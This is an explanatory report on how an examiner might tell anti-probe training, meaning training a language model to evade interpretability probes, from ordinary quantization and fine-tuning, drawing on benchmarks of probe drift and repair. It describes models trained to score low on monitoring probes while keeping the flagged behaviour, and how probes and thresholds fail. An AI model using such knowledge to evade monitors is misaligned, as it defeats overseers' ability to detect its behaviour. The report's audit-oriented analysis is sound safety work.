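# Mistaking ordinary model changes for training against interpretability probes

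## What would an examiner have to show, and what counts as a false positive?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers before it produces output. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful, from those numbers. Developers use probes to monitor the models they run, and outside auditors can too if they have access to a model's internals. But a developer can also use a probe's output to train the model itself, and the model may then score low on the probe while still behaving in the way that worried people. An examiner, meaning anyone who inspects the finished model without having watched its training, might try to work out from the internals whether this happened. This is hard because developers constantly change their models to save money, add abilities or improve safety, and these ordinary changes also disturb probes.

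### How a probe works

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a vector of numbers for every piece of the input, adds its own contribution and passes the sum to the next layer. These vectors are called activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, worked with four models whose activations hold between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers each. Unlike activations, a model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, stay the same from one input to the next until someone changes the model.

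Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds up the products and an offset, and returns the total as a score:

score = w · x + b

Here x is the activation, w the list of coefficients and b the offset. To build a harmfulness probe, a researcher records a model's activations at one layer on a few hundred labelled prompts, then fits w and b so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. The score depends only on the activation's position along the direction w. An update can therefore move activations far at right angles to w without changing any score, while even a small shift along w changes them all.

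The probe's user picks a threshold, and the probe flags any prompt that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. These two rates at a given threshold are the probe's operating point. Researchers more often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

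Suppose a probe gives four harmful prompts the scores 19, 17, 16 and 13, and five harmless prompts 15, 12, 11, 10 and 9. That makes twenty pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in nineteen of them (the exception is 13 against 15), so the AUC is 0.95. With the threshold at 14, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts and one of the five harmless ones. Now the developer updates the model and every score falls by 4:

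| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 19, 17, 16, 13 | 15, 13, 12, 9 |
| Harmless prompts | 15, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 11, 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| True-positive rate at threshold 14 | 75% | 25% |
| False-positive rate at threshold 14 | 20% | 0% |

The prompts stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change, but the probe now misses three out of four harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold to 10 restores the old operating point.

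Something similar happens with real models, though the scores can also move the other way. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in updated versions of public models. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the comparisons where the threshold failed, the AUC changed by at most 0.0058. A claim that "the probe still works" or "the probe has failed" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it refers to the false-positive rate or the AUC.

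Both the toy example and Shire and Kim's measurements concern a frozen probe, one fitted on an earlier version of a model and applied unchanged to a later one. A refitted probe is a new probe trained on the later version's activations. When a frozen probe fails and a refitted probe succeeds, the model still contains the information but represents it differently. Such a change is called representation drift, whatever its purpose.

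### The changes that developers make anyway

A benign update is a change made to reduce a model's cost or improve its ability or safety, with no probe in the training signal. Most of the benign updates an examiner will see come from six techniques.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so each weight shifts to a nearby value that the coarser format can hold. Developers do this to make the model use less memory and cost less to run, and they want its behaviour to stay the same.

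Distilling a small reasoning model now usually means training it on text that a stronger model has written. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the distilled models in Tsatsos's study on about 800,000 such samples. This training can change weights throughout the network, which developers accept because the small model gains reasoning skills that it would struggle to learn through reinforcement learning alone.

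Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the responses its developer wants. Each step adjusts the weights so that the model gives those examples a higher probability. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions, write in a certain format, or refuse dangerous requests. The last use is called safety fine-tuning.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. These extra weights form pairs of thin matrices whose products are added to the existing weight matrices. LoRA is popular for customizing models because it needs far less memory than training all the weights. The developer can keep the extra weights in a separate file or merge them into the model. A variant called QLoRA trains them on top of a quantized model.

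Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. It adjusts the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. A widely used version, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares each answer's probability with its probability under a fixed copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from changing too much. Developers like preference training because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing an ideal one.

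Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also begins with people comparing answers, but the developer uses their comparisons to train a separate reward model that predicts which answers people will like. The language model then generates answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make answers that score highly on the reward model more likely. The developer wants a model that people find helpful and that behaves acceptably. This training may change only part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues, whom Tsatsos cites, found that reinforcement-learning fine-tuning updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters.

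Developers can combine these techniques, for example by running DPO through LoRA. A typical chat model has gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF before anyone quantizes it. An examiner who compares the first version of a model with the last will therefore usually see the combined effects of several updates. The name of a technique also doesn't establish that an update is benign. "Fine-tuned with LoRA" describes how the weights changed, but a probe could still have helped decide the direction of the change.

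### Three claims that are easy to run together

Anti-probe training favours lower scores on a probe, either by rewarding the model for them directly or by selecting among candidate models by their scores. Experiments have shown that developers can train a model to score lower on a probe, sometimes without removing the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. Deliberate obfuscation is anti-probe training done to hide something from an examiner.

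Anyone who accuses a developer of deliberate obfuscation based on a model's internals makes three claims, each of which can be true while the next is false: that the internals are unusual, that a probe's output shaped the training, and that someone meant to hide something.

A company might fine-tune its assistant on customer-service transcripts and find that last year's harmfulness probe no longer works. The model's internals have become unusual by that probe's standard, even though no probe was used in the training. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes on two public models, then put the models through routine updates with no probe in the training signal. He found that fine-tuning often made the frozen probes much less accurate.

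*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, describes training models against a probe. The researchers' stated aim was to make models more honest and less willing to help with harmful requests. After training, they found that a refitted probe could still detect the property in question about as well as a probe on the original model. A probe clearly shaped this training, but the researchers disclosed it, and there are several other legitimate reasons to train this way.

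Using a probe in training does not seem to always leave unusual internals behind. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small model to write less toxic replies, using either a probe or an ordinary text classifier to judge them. They then tested the resulting models with other probes that had not been used in training. These reached an AUC of 0.938 on the model trained with a probe, but only 0.866 on the model trained with the classifier. An examiner who took weaker probe performance as the sign of training against probes would have picked the wrong model. The experiment used a single random seed, and Wehner and Fritz call the results noisy, so it does not establish that probe-guided training generally leaves probes working better, but even one such case shows that an examiner cannot reliably infer how a model was trained from the AUC alone.

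Forensic scientists have long handled the same problem by fixing the level of a claim before they weigh the evidence for it. The University of Dundee's *Hierarchy of propositions* distinguishes claims about an offence, an activity, the source of a trace and the "sub-source", which for a DNA profile means whose DNA it is, regardless of which body fluid it came from. Its companion page, *Activity level propositions*, gives the example of a defendant who kicked the claimant. The kick may have been lawful, so proving that it happened does not prove assault. Applied to models, "a probe's output shaped the training" is a claim about an activity, and "someone meant to hide something" is much closer to a claim about an offence. Gill (2020), writing about DNA in *Forensic Science International: Genetics*, says that the value of the evidence at one level cannot be carried over to a higher one, and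 that the scientist has to calculate it afresh. If a frozen probe collapses after an update, that may be very strong evidence that the activations moved. How strongly it supports anti-probe training has to be calculated separately, and it may be almost no evidence of intent.

*Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) explains that the jury usually addresses questions about the offence, while forensic scientists keep to questions about activities and sources. An examiner who has only a model's weights is in the same position as the forensic scientist.

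### What the examiner has to work with

Auditors commonly describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but they do not agree on where activations belong. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) activations come with white-box access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) an evaluator with grey-box access already gets a limited view of them. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a grey-box investigator has logs and prompts but none of the model's internals. They add that real access is often fragmented anyway, with weights but no training data, say. It is more useful to list the actual items. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in its training.)

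| What the examiner holds | Comparisons it allows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The final weights only | A new probe on the model's own activations, set against the model's behaviour; the same measurements on other public models | Whether anything moved, since there is no earlier state to compare |
| An earlier checkpoint as well | The difference between the two sets of weights; the drift in activations on the same prompts; a probe fitted on the earlier version and frozen | Why the activations moved |
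| The original probe and its threshold as well | The AUC and the operating point of that very probe, before and after | Whether the probe had any part in the training |
| Training records | Whether a probe's output entered the training signal or the choice between candidate models | Whether the records are complete, and what the purpose was |

An examiner who lacks the original probe can fit a substitute on the earlier checkpoint. But if the developer trained against a probe that reads a different layer or property, the substitute may show no change. An examiner who has the original probe but not the earlier checkpoint can score only the final model, and must rely on someone else's report of the earlier score.

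Even with both checkpoints, an examiner needs some idea of how much an ordinary update changes a model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) studies hidden triggers planted in models. Its auditor has the suspect model, its base checkpoint, and a few clean fine-tunes of the same base to calibrate against. Five clean fine-tunes were enough for calibration. Five may not be enough for detecting anti-probe training, because a planted trigger and a lowered probe score need not leave comparable traces.

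Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat weight comparison and activation probing as indicators that don't prove a cause, and they want investigators to consider a benign explanation throughout. They also note that training data and a model's development history are often the most informative and durable evidence, but usually remain with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company could give an auditor, including weights, activations, checkpoint histories, training run records, approval emails, decision logs and interviews with staff. Run records could show that a probe was in the training loop, but an examiner would need the emails, logs and interviews to find out why.

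### Whose false positive?

The term "false positive" has two meanings in this subject, and they are easy to confuse because a probe is involved in both.

A probe gives a false positive when it flags a harmless prompt. Tsatsos measured how often this happens with probes fitted on four base models. At the default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These errors inconvenience users, but they are not evidence of how anyone trained the model.

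An examiner's false positive is a benign update that the examiner classes as anti-probe training. The error misjudges a whole model and harms its developer. The false-positive rate is the share of benign updates that the examiner's test would pick out. If the test picked out 8 of 100 models that had gone through only benign updates, the rate would be 8%. Estimating a probe's false-positive rate takes many harmless prompts, which are easy to get. Estimating the examiner's takes many models whose training history is known for certain, which are much harder to get. The examiner also needs to know how often the test picks out models that did go through anti-probe training, because the weight of an unusual reading depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the reading turns up after anti-probe training than after benign updates.

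A probe's false positives can fall while an examiner's become more likely. In the numerical example above, the update cut the probe's false-positive rate from 20% to zero, but it also cut detection from 75% to 25%, which is the kind of drop a suspicious examiner would look for. If the update was an ordinary fine-tune, an examiner who concludes from that drop that the model was trained against the probe has made a false positive.

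Whether an examiner has made an error also depends on what the examiner claimed. An examiner who reports that a fine-tuned model's activations have moved is right if they have, even if no probe was used in training. It is a false positive if the examiner then attributes the movement to training against a probe. An examiner who called Wehner and Fritz's probe-trained model a case of anti-probe training would have been correct. Calling it deliberate obfuscation would have been a mistake about the two researchers' purpose, and measuring the model's activations could not have corrected it.

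## Does an old probe still work after a model is quantized or fine-tuned?

An examiner needs to know how often ordinary updates make probes fail before drawing conclusions from a failed probe. Duan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, designed his June 2026 benchmark to measure this. Fine-tuning caused a large drop in a frozen probe's AUC in nearly half of the cases he tested, while quantization alone rarely did much harm.

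### How the benchmark works

Duan (2026), in *Do Safety Monitors Stay Reliable After an Update?*, an alternative version of the benchmark paper, took two public chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They have roughly 2 billion and 7 billion weights. For each model he trained probes for four tasks, which he calls monitors:

- The harmfulness monitor separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.
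- The personal-information monitor picks out text that contains personal data.
- The refusal monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Its prompts come from XSTest, a public test set for models that refuse too readily.
- The high-stakes monitor uses artificial prompts, written in matched versions on the same topics, that differ in how much is at stake.

Duan used 1,000 prompts per monitor where he could, with 70% for training and the rest for testing. Each probe took as input the activation at the prompt's last token (a token is a word or part of a word) at one of six layers. For every combination of model, monitor and layer, he trained five probes, each on a different random 85% of the training prompts. He then froze the probes and applied them to updated versions of the two models.

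Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. INT8 and NF4 store each weight in 8 and 4 bits, respectively, GPTQ and AWQ also compress only the weights, and W8A8 uses 8 bits for both weights and activations. Three updates were LoRA adapters, which are sets of extra weights, one each trained to follow general instructions, refuse unsafe requests, and rewrite text without personal information. Another three merged these adapters into the model's weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter, trained on safety data on top of a model in NF4 format.

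Duan calls each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe a cell. The design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, of which he completed 2,520. The missing 360 are Gemma cells for GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8, because he found no public versions of Gemma in those formats.

Duan set his criteria before the full run. A cell counts only if the probe's AUC was at least 0.75 before the update, and all 2,520 cells met that threshold. A "big drop" means the AUC fell by 0.05 or more. An "operational failure" means it ended below 0.70, which he treats as unusable regardless of where it started. Since every probe started at 0.75 or higher, every operational failure is also a big drop.

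### Results by update

| Update | Big drops | Operational failures | Median change in AUC | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 1.46% | 0% | −0.0021 | 480 |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 3.33% | 0% | −0.0059 | 240 |
| W8A8 | 0.83% | 0% | −0.0062 | 120 |
| LoRA | 43.33% | 13.75% | −0.0374 | 720 |
| Merged LoRA | 43.19% | 13.75% | −0.0381 | 720 |
| QLoRA | 53.75% | 13.75% | −0.0571 | 240 |

The five forms of quantization together caused 16 big drops in 840 cells, or 1.90%, and no operational failures. The contrast with fine-tuning held when Duan set the cut-off for a big drop anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07. The rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for each kind of fine-tuning.

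Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference to probe failures. Of the cells with a big drop under either the separate or the merged adapter, 98% had one under both. The damage therefore comes from what the adapter learned, not from whether it was merged. An examiner who receives a merged model should expect the same probe failures, even with no sign that it ever had an adapter.

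Duan suggests a reason for the split. Engineers design quantization methods to preserve a model's outputs, and this seems to keep the activations roughly unchanged too, at least along the directions his probes read. Fine-tuning rewards the model for new outputs but not for keeping its internals the same. He presents this as an interpretation that fits the results, since he measured where probes fail but not why. A stable AUC also doesn't show how much quantization moved the activations in other directions.

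Duan concludes that NF4 quantization is nearly harmless alone but damaging when combined with fine-tuning. However, his QLoRA adapters were trained only on safety data, whereas the LoRA figure averages over general, safety and privacy training. QLoRA's figure is ten points higher, and some of that gap could come from the difference in data.

The percentages also look more precise than they are. Duan gives a 95% confidence interval of 39.8% to 47.0% for LoRA's big drops, using a formula that treats the 720 cells as independent. But the five probes in each group were trained on overlapping prompts, and all the probes on an updated model are affected by the same weight changes. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four for each model. When Duan retrained the safety adapter with three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, which is a substantial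 part of the typical LoRA drop. An examiner judges whole models, and eight adapters are too few to estimate the share of fine-tuned models on which a given probe would fail.

### Results by monitor

The damage also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Each monitor has 630 cells, 210 from quantization and 420 from fine-tuning. The last column gives the rate of big drops after fine-tuning alone, as a range estimated from Duan's totals. The estimate is close because quantization caused only 16 big drops across all four monitors.

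| Monitor | Median change in AUC | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | −0.0886 | 57.14% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | −0.0240 | 35.87% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | −0.0142 | 20.95% | 28–31% |
| Refusal | −0.0052 | 7.94% | 8–12% |

After an ordinary fine-tune, a big drop was normal for a personal-information probe but uncommon for a refusal probe. The personal-information probes started out weaker, with a median AUC of 0.85 compared with 0.95 for harmfulness. Duan adds that personal data may show up in activations as a fine detail that training easily displaces, while harmfulness is a broader distinction.

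In Duan's experiments, the subject of the fine-tuning also mattered, though not consistently. Training a model to remove personal information did the most damage to the personal-information probes, even though the training involved no probe. Training it to refuse unsafe requests left the refusal probes comparatively stable. An examiner who finds that a developer's personal-information probe has collapsed while the other probes still work may therefore be seeing the effect of ordinary privacy training rather than training against the probe.

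A small fall in AUC can hide a larger fall in the share of harmful prompts a probe catches. With a threshold that flags 1% of negative examples, the median harmfulness probe caught 10 percentage points fewer of the harmful prompts after an update, although its AUC fell by only 0.024. The threshold was reset for each updated model, so this result doesn't show how the probe would perform if a developer kept the old threshold.

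Duan also tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model, using information such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC and the spacing of the two classes in the original activations. He compared his predictions with simple averages over similar cells. For a family of updates missing from the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best averages. For an unfamiliar model, the improvement was 0.03, below the 0.05 he had set as a meaningful gain. An examiner could use such a forecast to estimate the drop to expect from a benign update, but results from two models are weak evidence that it would work on a third.

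### Does the information disappear or move?

To find out whether the updates had erased the information or only moved it, Duan took 42 cells and compared three AUCs on the same test prompts: the original probe on the original model, the frozen probe on the updated model, and a refitted probe on the updated model. The share of the loss that refitting recovers is

recovery = (refitted AUC − frozen AUC) / (original AUC − frozen AUC)

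If a probe falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and a refitted probe reaches 0.947, refitting has recovered 0.147 of the 0.15 lost, or 98%. The median recovery across Duan's 42 cells was 98.1%. In most of these cases, a refitted linear probe could still read the information.

The three safety adapters trained with different random seeds showed similar patterns of damage, so the damage did not come from one unusual training run. Duan also tested whether the last token of the prompt was an unusually fragile place to read activations. In 12 cells, he read them from the model's generated responses instead, and the drop was larger in the responses (0.082) than at the last prompt token (0.030).

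A probe refitted on labelled activations from the updated model may rely on a different cue that happens to separate the same prompts. Its success shows that the property is still readable, but not that the old signal survived and moved. Testing that requires repairing the old probe without using labels.

### Mapping the new activations back to the old ones

Such a repair is possible when both versions of the model are available. The researcher runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions and records the activations at the same layer. Each prompt then gives a pair, x from the old model and x′ from the new one. Next, the researcher looks for a matrix A that turns each new activation into something as close as possible to its old partner, by minimizing

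Σ ‖A x′ − x‖²

over all the pairs. Finally, the old probe scores A x′ in place of x′, with its coefficients and offset unchanged. The labels play no part in fitting A, so the map cannot teach the probe a new way to recognize harmful prompts.

According to Shire and Kim, Duan describes a map of this kind but does not say how he fitted it. They tried two common methods. Ridge regression lets the map stretch and mix the activation's numbers but penalizes large entries in A, which stops it from fitting noise. The Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections, so lengths and angles stay the same.

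Duan tested his map on a selected grid of 216 cells. Shire and Kim report that 111 of these needed repair and that the map repaired them all. A repair counted if the map recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70, which is a fairly generous standard. A probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.60 would pass at 0.71, after regaining little more than a third of its loss. The result is good evidence that these probes became useful again, but not that they all returned to their original accuracy.

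A repair like this needs a random control. The researcher can replace A with a random matrix, or fit A on shuffled pairs, where each new activation is matched with the old activation from a different prompt. If the control also restores the AUC, the improvement might come from rescaling the activations or pulling them towards their old average. If only the properly fitted map works, chance and generic rescaling are poor explanations, and the repair must depend on matching each prompt's activations across the two models. But the control can't show why the activations moved, because fine-tuning and anti-probe training could both produce changes that a linear map reverses.

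The map also repairs the ranking of prompts more reliably than it repairs the threshold. Shire and Kim fitted both kinds of map on benign prompts in 27 comparisons, keeping the probe and threshold frozen. The AUC had stayed high even without a map, so they looked at the false-positive rate. That rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with the ridge map and in 13 with the Procrustes map. They also describe another 2026 study, which followed OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through several stages of training. In that study, a label-free map closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes, but it sometimes fell short of the refitted probe or made the frozen probe worse.

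### Do other experiments agree?

One close replication found the same split between quantization and fine-tuning. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on XSTest prompts for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They say Duan used both models, but his smaller model was Gemma, so the 3B results are new. After training the probes, they froze them and either quantized the models or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 examples to refuse unsafe requests. The table gives the change in AUC in points of 0.01, averaged over the six layers Duan used. Where a setting has two results, the table gives both.

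| Model | INT8 / NF4 | QLoRA, 256 / 512 examples | LoRA, 256 / 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.3 / −3.6 | −9.3 / −9.8 | −9.7 / −8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.3 / −0.2 | −4.8 / −5.8 | −8.1 / −5.1 |

Fine-tuning hurt the old probes' performance far more than quantization did on both models. Quantization did more harm on the smaller model, but most of that drop came from one layer. QLoRA was not consistently worse than LoRA, which gives more reason to doubt Duan's ranking of the two. Bakker and Louizos repeated each kind of fine-tuning with three random seeds, so their averages cover 24 trained adapters, three times as many as Duan's.

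Duan's finding that fine-tuning hardly affected his refusal monitor, which was built from XSTest, is less well supported. Using the same prompts and layers and one of the same models, Bakker and Louizos saw average losses of about 5 to 8 points after refusal training. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the studies used different training data and Duan's rate pools two models and several subjects. Still, an examiner should not treat a refusal probe's failure after fine-tuning as suspicious on the assumption that such probes normally survive it.

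Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe that measures how far an activation's direction is from those of a fixed set of reference prompts, called anchors, and combines these measurements across all six layers. On the 7B model, this probe lost at most 1.2 points after fine-tuning. A version that used anchors at a single layer lost between 6.5 and 13 points, more than the ordinary probe in every setting. Anchors alone evidently do not protect a probe, and much of the protection may come from combining layers. Two examiners using different probes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same harmless update.

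Shire and Kim found much less damage to the AUC than Duan did. None of their 18 main comparisons of public model updates showed a big drop or an operational failure by Duan's criteria. Six of those updates turned a base model into a chat model, which involves much more training than a small adapter does. They also ran nine LoRA fine-tunes of their own on Mistral-7B. The median change in AUC was about −0.009, a quarter of Duan's −0.037 for LoRA. They say they cannot explain the gap because the model, data, task and amount of training all differ.

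The choice of layer may explain some of the difference. Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer where the probe worked best before the update, while Duan pooled six fixed layers. At other layers in Shire and Kim's public updates, the AUC fell by as much as 0.106. Their probes also averaged activations over many tokens instead of reading only the last one. A rate measured with one probing method may not apply to another.

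The amount of training also doesn't reliably predict whether an old probe will still work. Duan tested only one main size of update for each kind of fine-tuning, so he could not say whether longer training does more harm. Shire and Kim stopped their fine-tunes after 25, 100 and 400 steps, and the false-positive rate at the old threshold was furthest from its target after 25 steps. A developer who says a model had only "a light fine-tune" may be telling the truth even if an old probe fails badly.

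### Why the model's history matters

Suppose an examiner tests a model with 24 frozen probes, one for each of Duan's four monitors at each of his six layers. At his average rates, a LoRA fine-tune would produce about ten big drops and three operational failures. Quantization alone would produce about one big drop for every two models tested, and no operational failures. If the examiner reports only the worst of the 24 results, they will nearly always report a failure for a fine-tuned model, even if nobody used a probe in its training.

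A failed probe is therefore an ordinary finding if the developer is known to have fine-tuned the model. It is more surprising if the probe usually survives that kind of update, but such expectations are still uncertain, given the disagreement over refusal probes. All these rates come from benign updates to models with at most 9 billion weights. Neither Duan nor Bakker and Louizos trained any model against a probe, so an examiner cannot tell from their results whether big drops are more common after anti-probe training.

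If the developer says the model was only quantized, the same failure deserves more attention. Duan saw no probe fall below 0.70 in 840 quantization cells. A collapse would suggest that something else had changed the weights, but the most ordinary explanation is that the developer fine-tuned the model before quantizing it and failed to mention this. An examiner who has the earlier checkpoint can quantize it in the same format and see whether the probe fails again. Reproducing a fine-tune is harder because the examiner would also need the developer's training data and settings.

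## What does quantization change inside a model that still behaves the same?

Old probes usually keep working after a developer quantizes a model, but each probe reads only one direction in the activations. Among researchers who measured other aspects of quantized models, some found almost no change, while others found enough for a simple classifier to recognize a quantized model nearly every time. An examiner who treats unusual internals as a warning sign first needs to know how much quantization alone can change them.

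### How rounding reaches the activations

The simplest form of quantization is round-to-nearest. It splits the weights into groups, gives each group a step size, and moves every weight to the nearest whole multiple of that step. With b bits per weight, the largest weight in the group sets the step:

step = largest absolute weight / (2^(b−1) − 1)

The divisor is 7 at 4 bits and 127 at 8 bits. If a group's largest weight is 0.70, the step is 0.10 at 4 bits and about 0.0055 at 8 bits. Four weights in that group would change as follows:

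| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.33 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 0.700 | −0.331 | 0.121 | 0.039 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

A layer multiplies its weights by the numbers it receives and adds up the products. If these four weights receive 2, 1, 3 and 1, the original weights give 1.47 and the 4-bit weights give 1.40. If they receive 1, 3, 1 and 1, the results are −0.13 and −0.10. The same rounding lowers the output by 0.07 for the first set of inputs and raises it by 0.03 for the second. The next layer starts from these altered numbers and adds its own errors.

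These errors depend on the input. Because the rounded weights stay fixed, a given prompt produces the same error every time, and similar prompts produce similar errors.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, measured the rounding error in Gemma-2-2B. The error averaged 1.2% of the size of the weights at 8 bits and roughly doubled with each bit removed, reaching 21.4% at 4 bits. Duan used round-to-nearest throughout, whereas GPTQ and AWQ, two of the methods in his probe benchmark, use sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

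### Blurred features and steady predictions

Duan asked whether quantization preserves the features that researchers use to interpret a model. An activation mixes many properties in the same few thousand numbers, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network trained to separate those properties. Its encoder converts an activation into a much longer list of values, called features, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Training favours accurate rebuilding with as few non-zero values as possible. Researchers can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it.

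He took public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and for Pythia-70M, a research model with only 70 million weights. For Gemma, he ran about 500,000 tokens of text through the original and rounded versions and passed the activations from layer 12 through the same SAE. Because he held the SAE fixed, any change in a feature had to come from the model. He correlated each feature's values before and after rounding, and classed the feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5. He counted only active features, those that were non-zero on more than 0.1% of tokens, and Gemma had 7,144 of them.

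| Bits per weight | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model gave the actual next token a geometric mean probability of 1 in 50. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved although nearly a fifth of its features had degraded, so a developer who checked only perplexity would have missed this degradation.

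The improvement deserves some caution because the original model did very poorly on Duan's main test, with a perplexity of 459 on text cut into blocks of 256 tokens. With up to 2,048 tokens of context, its perplexity was 46, and rounding still lowered it by 6.5% at 7 bits and 3.5% at 6 bits. The 7-bit gain also recurred in five random samples of text. But 46 is still high for a model of this size, so the results support the claim that perplexity can miss changes in features more strongly than the claim that rounding improves a model. At 4 bits, perplexity rose by 46%, so that model no longer behaved like the original.

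The survival rates also depend on Duan's choice of cut-off. At 6 bits, the median correlation for Gemma's features was 0.903, just above his cut-off, so almost exactly half of them survived. For Pythia at 6 bits, lowering the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.80 would raise the survival rate from 44% to 80%. Duan describes most of the affected features as blurred rather than destroyed, and no Gemma feature's correlation fell below 0.5 until he went down to 5 bits.

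The choice of layer made an even larger difference. At 6 bits, 62.4% of Pythia's features survived at layer 4, but 99.95% survived at layer 2. Duan presents layer 2 as a check that his result holds at more than one layer. Survival also declines there, but the decline starts at much lower precision, perhaps because rounding errors build up as activations pass through the network.

Within a layer, features with a weak signal were the least likely to survive. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak values, 5% survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks. Duan predicted with an AUC of 0.97 which features would survive, using four statistics from the original model. He attributes the losses to rounding, which adds a disturbance that obscures weak signals but not strong ones.

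If so, other disturbances of a similar size should blur the same features. Duan tested this with magnitude pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero. He pruned about 16% of Gemma's weights, enough to roughly match the perplexity of the 6-bit version. After pruning, 61.4% of features did not survive, compared with 48.7% after rounding. The number of features lost in both cases, divided by the number lost in either, was 0.79. Given the sizes of the two groups, this means pruning blurred nearly every feature that rounding had blurred. The two methods also ranked features by damage in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

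An examiner therefore can't tell from a list of blurred features which operation blurred them. Weak features may be fragile under any broad disturbance of the weights. Duan didn't train a model against a probe, so we don't know whether that would produce a different pattern.

### A fingerprint in the activations but barely in the text

A change too small to affect most features can still be easy to detect. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) tests whether a linear classifier can recognize a model's precision from its activations. The researchers used GPTQ to make 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four chat models with between 8 and 32 billion weights. They ran the same 3,000 prompts through the original and both quantized versions of each model. They trained the classifier on the activations from 2,100 prompts, tested it on 450, and reserved the rest for tuning.

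Before the first quantized layer, the classifier identified which of the three versions it was reading no better than chance (33.3%), using the activation at the prompt's last token. Immediately after that layer, its accuracy rose to nearly 100% and stayed there through the middle of the network. Accuracy declined over the final third but remained above 80%. The classifier did equally well when the researchers scaled every activation to the same length, so the information lay in the activations' direction. Length alone gave at most about 60% accuracy.

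A model's version could usually be identified from a single activation, but its answers contained far less information about its precision. Izawa and colleagues had each version answer the questions, fed those answers to the original 16-bit model, and trained a classifier on the resulting activations. Its accuracy was just under 40%. The 4-bit answers did differ slightly from the others. After further training, a model that saw answers from all three versions side by side could pick out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time, but the 8-bit and 16-bit answers remained hard to tell apart. The 8-bit GPTQ versions also behaved like the originals by ordinary standards, scoring within 0.2 points of them on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark.

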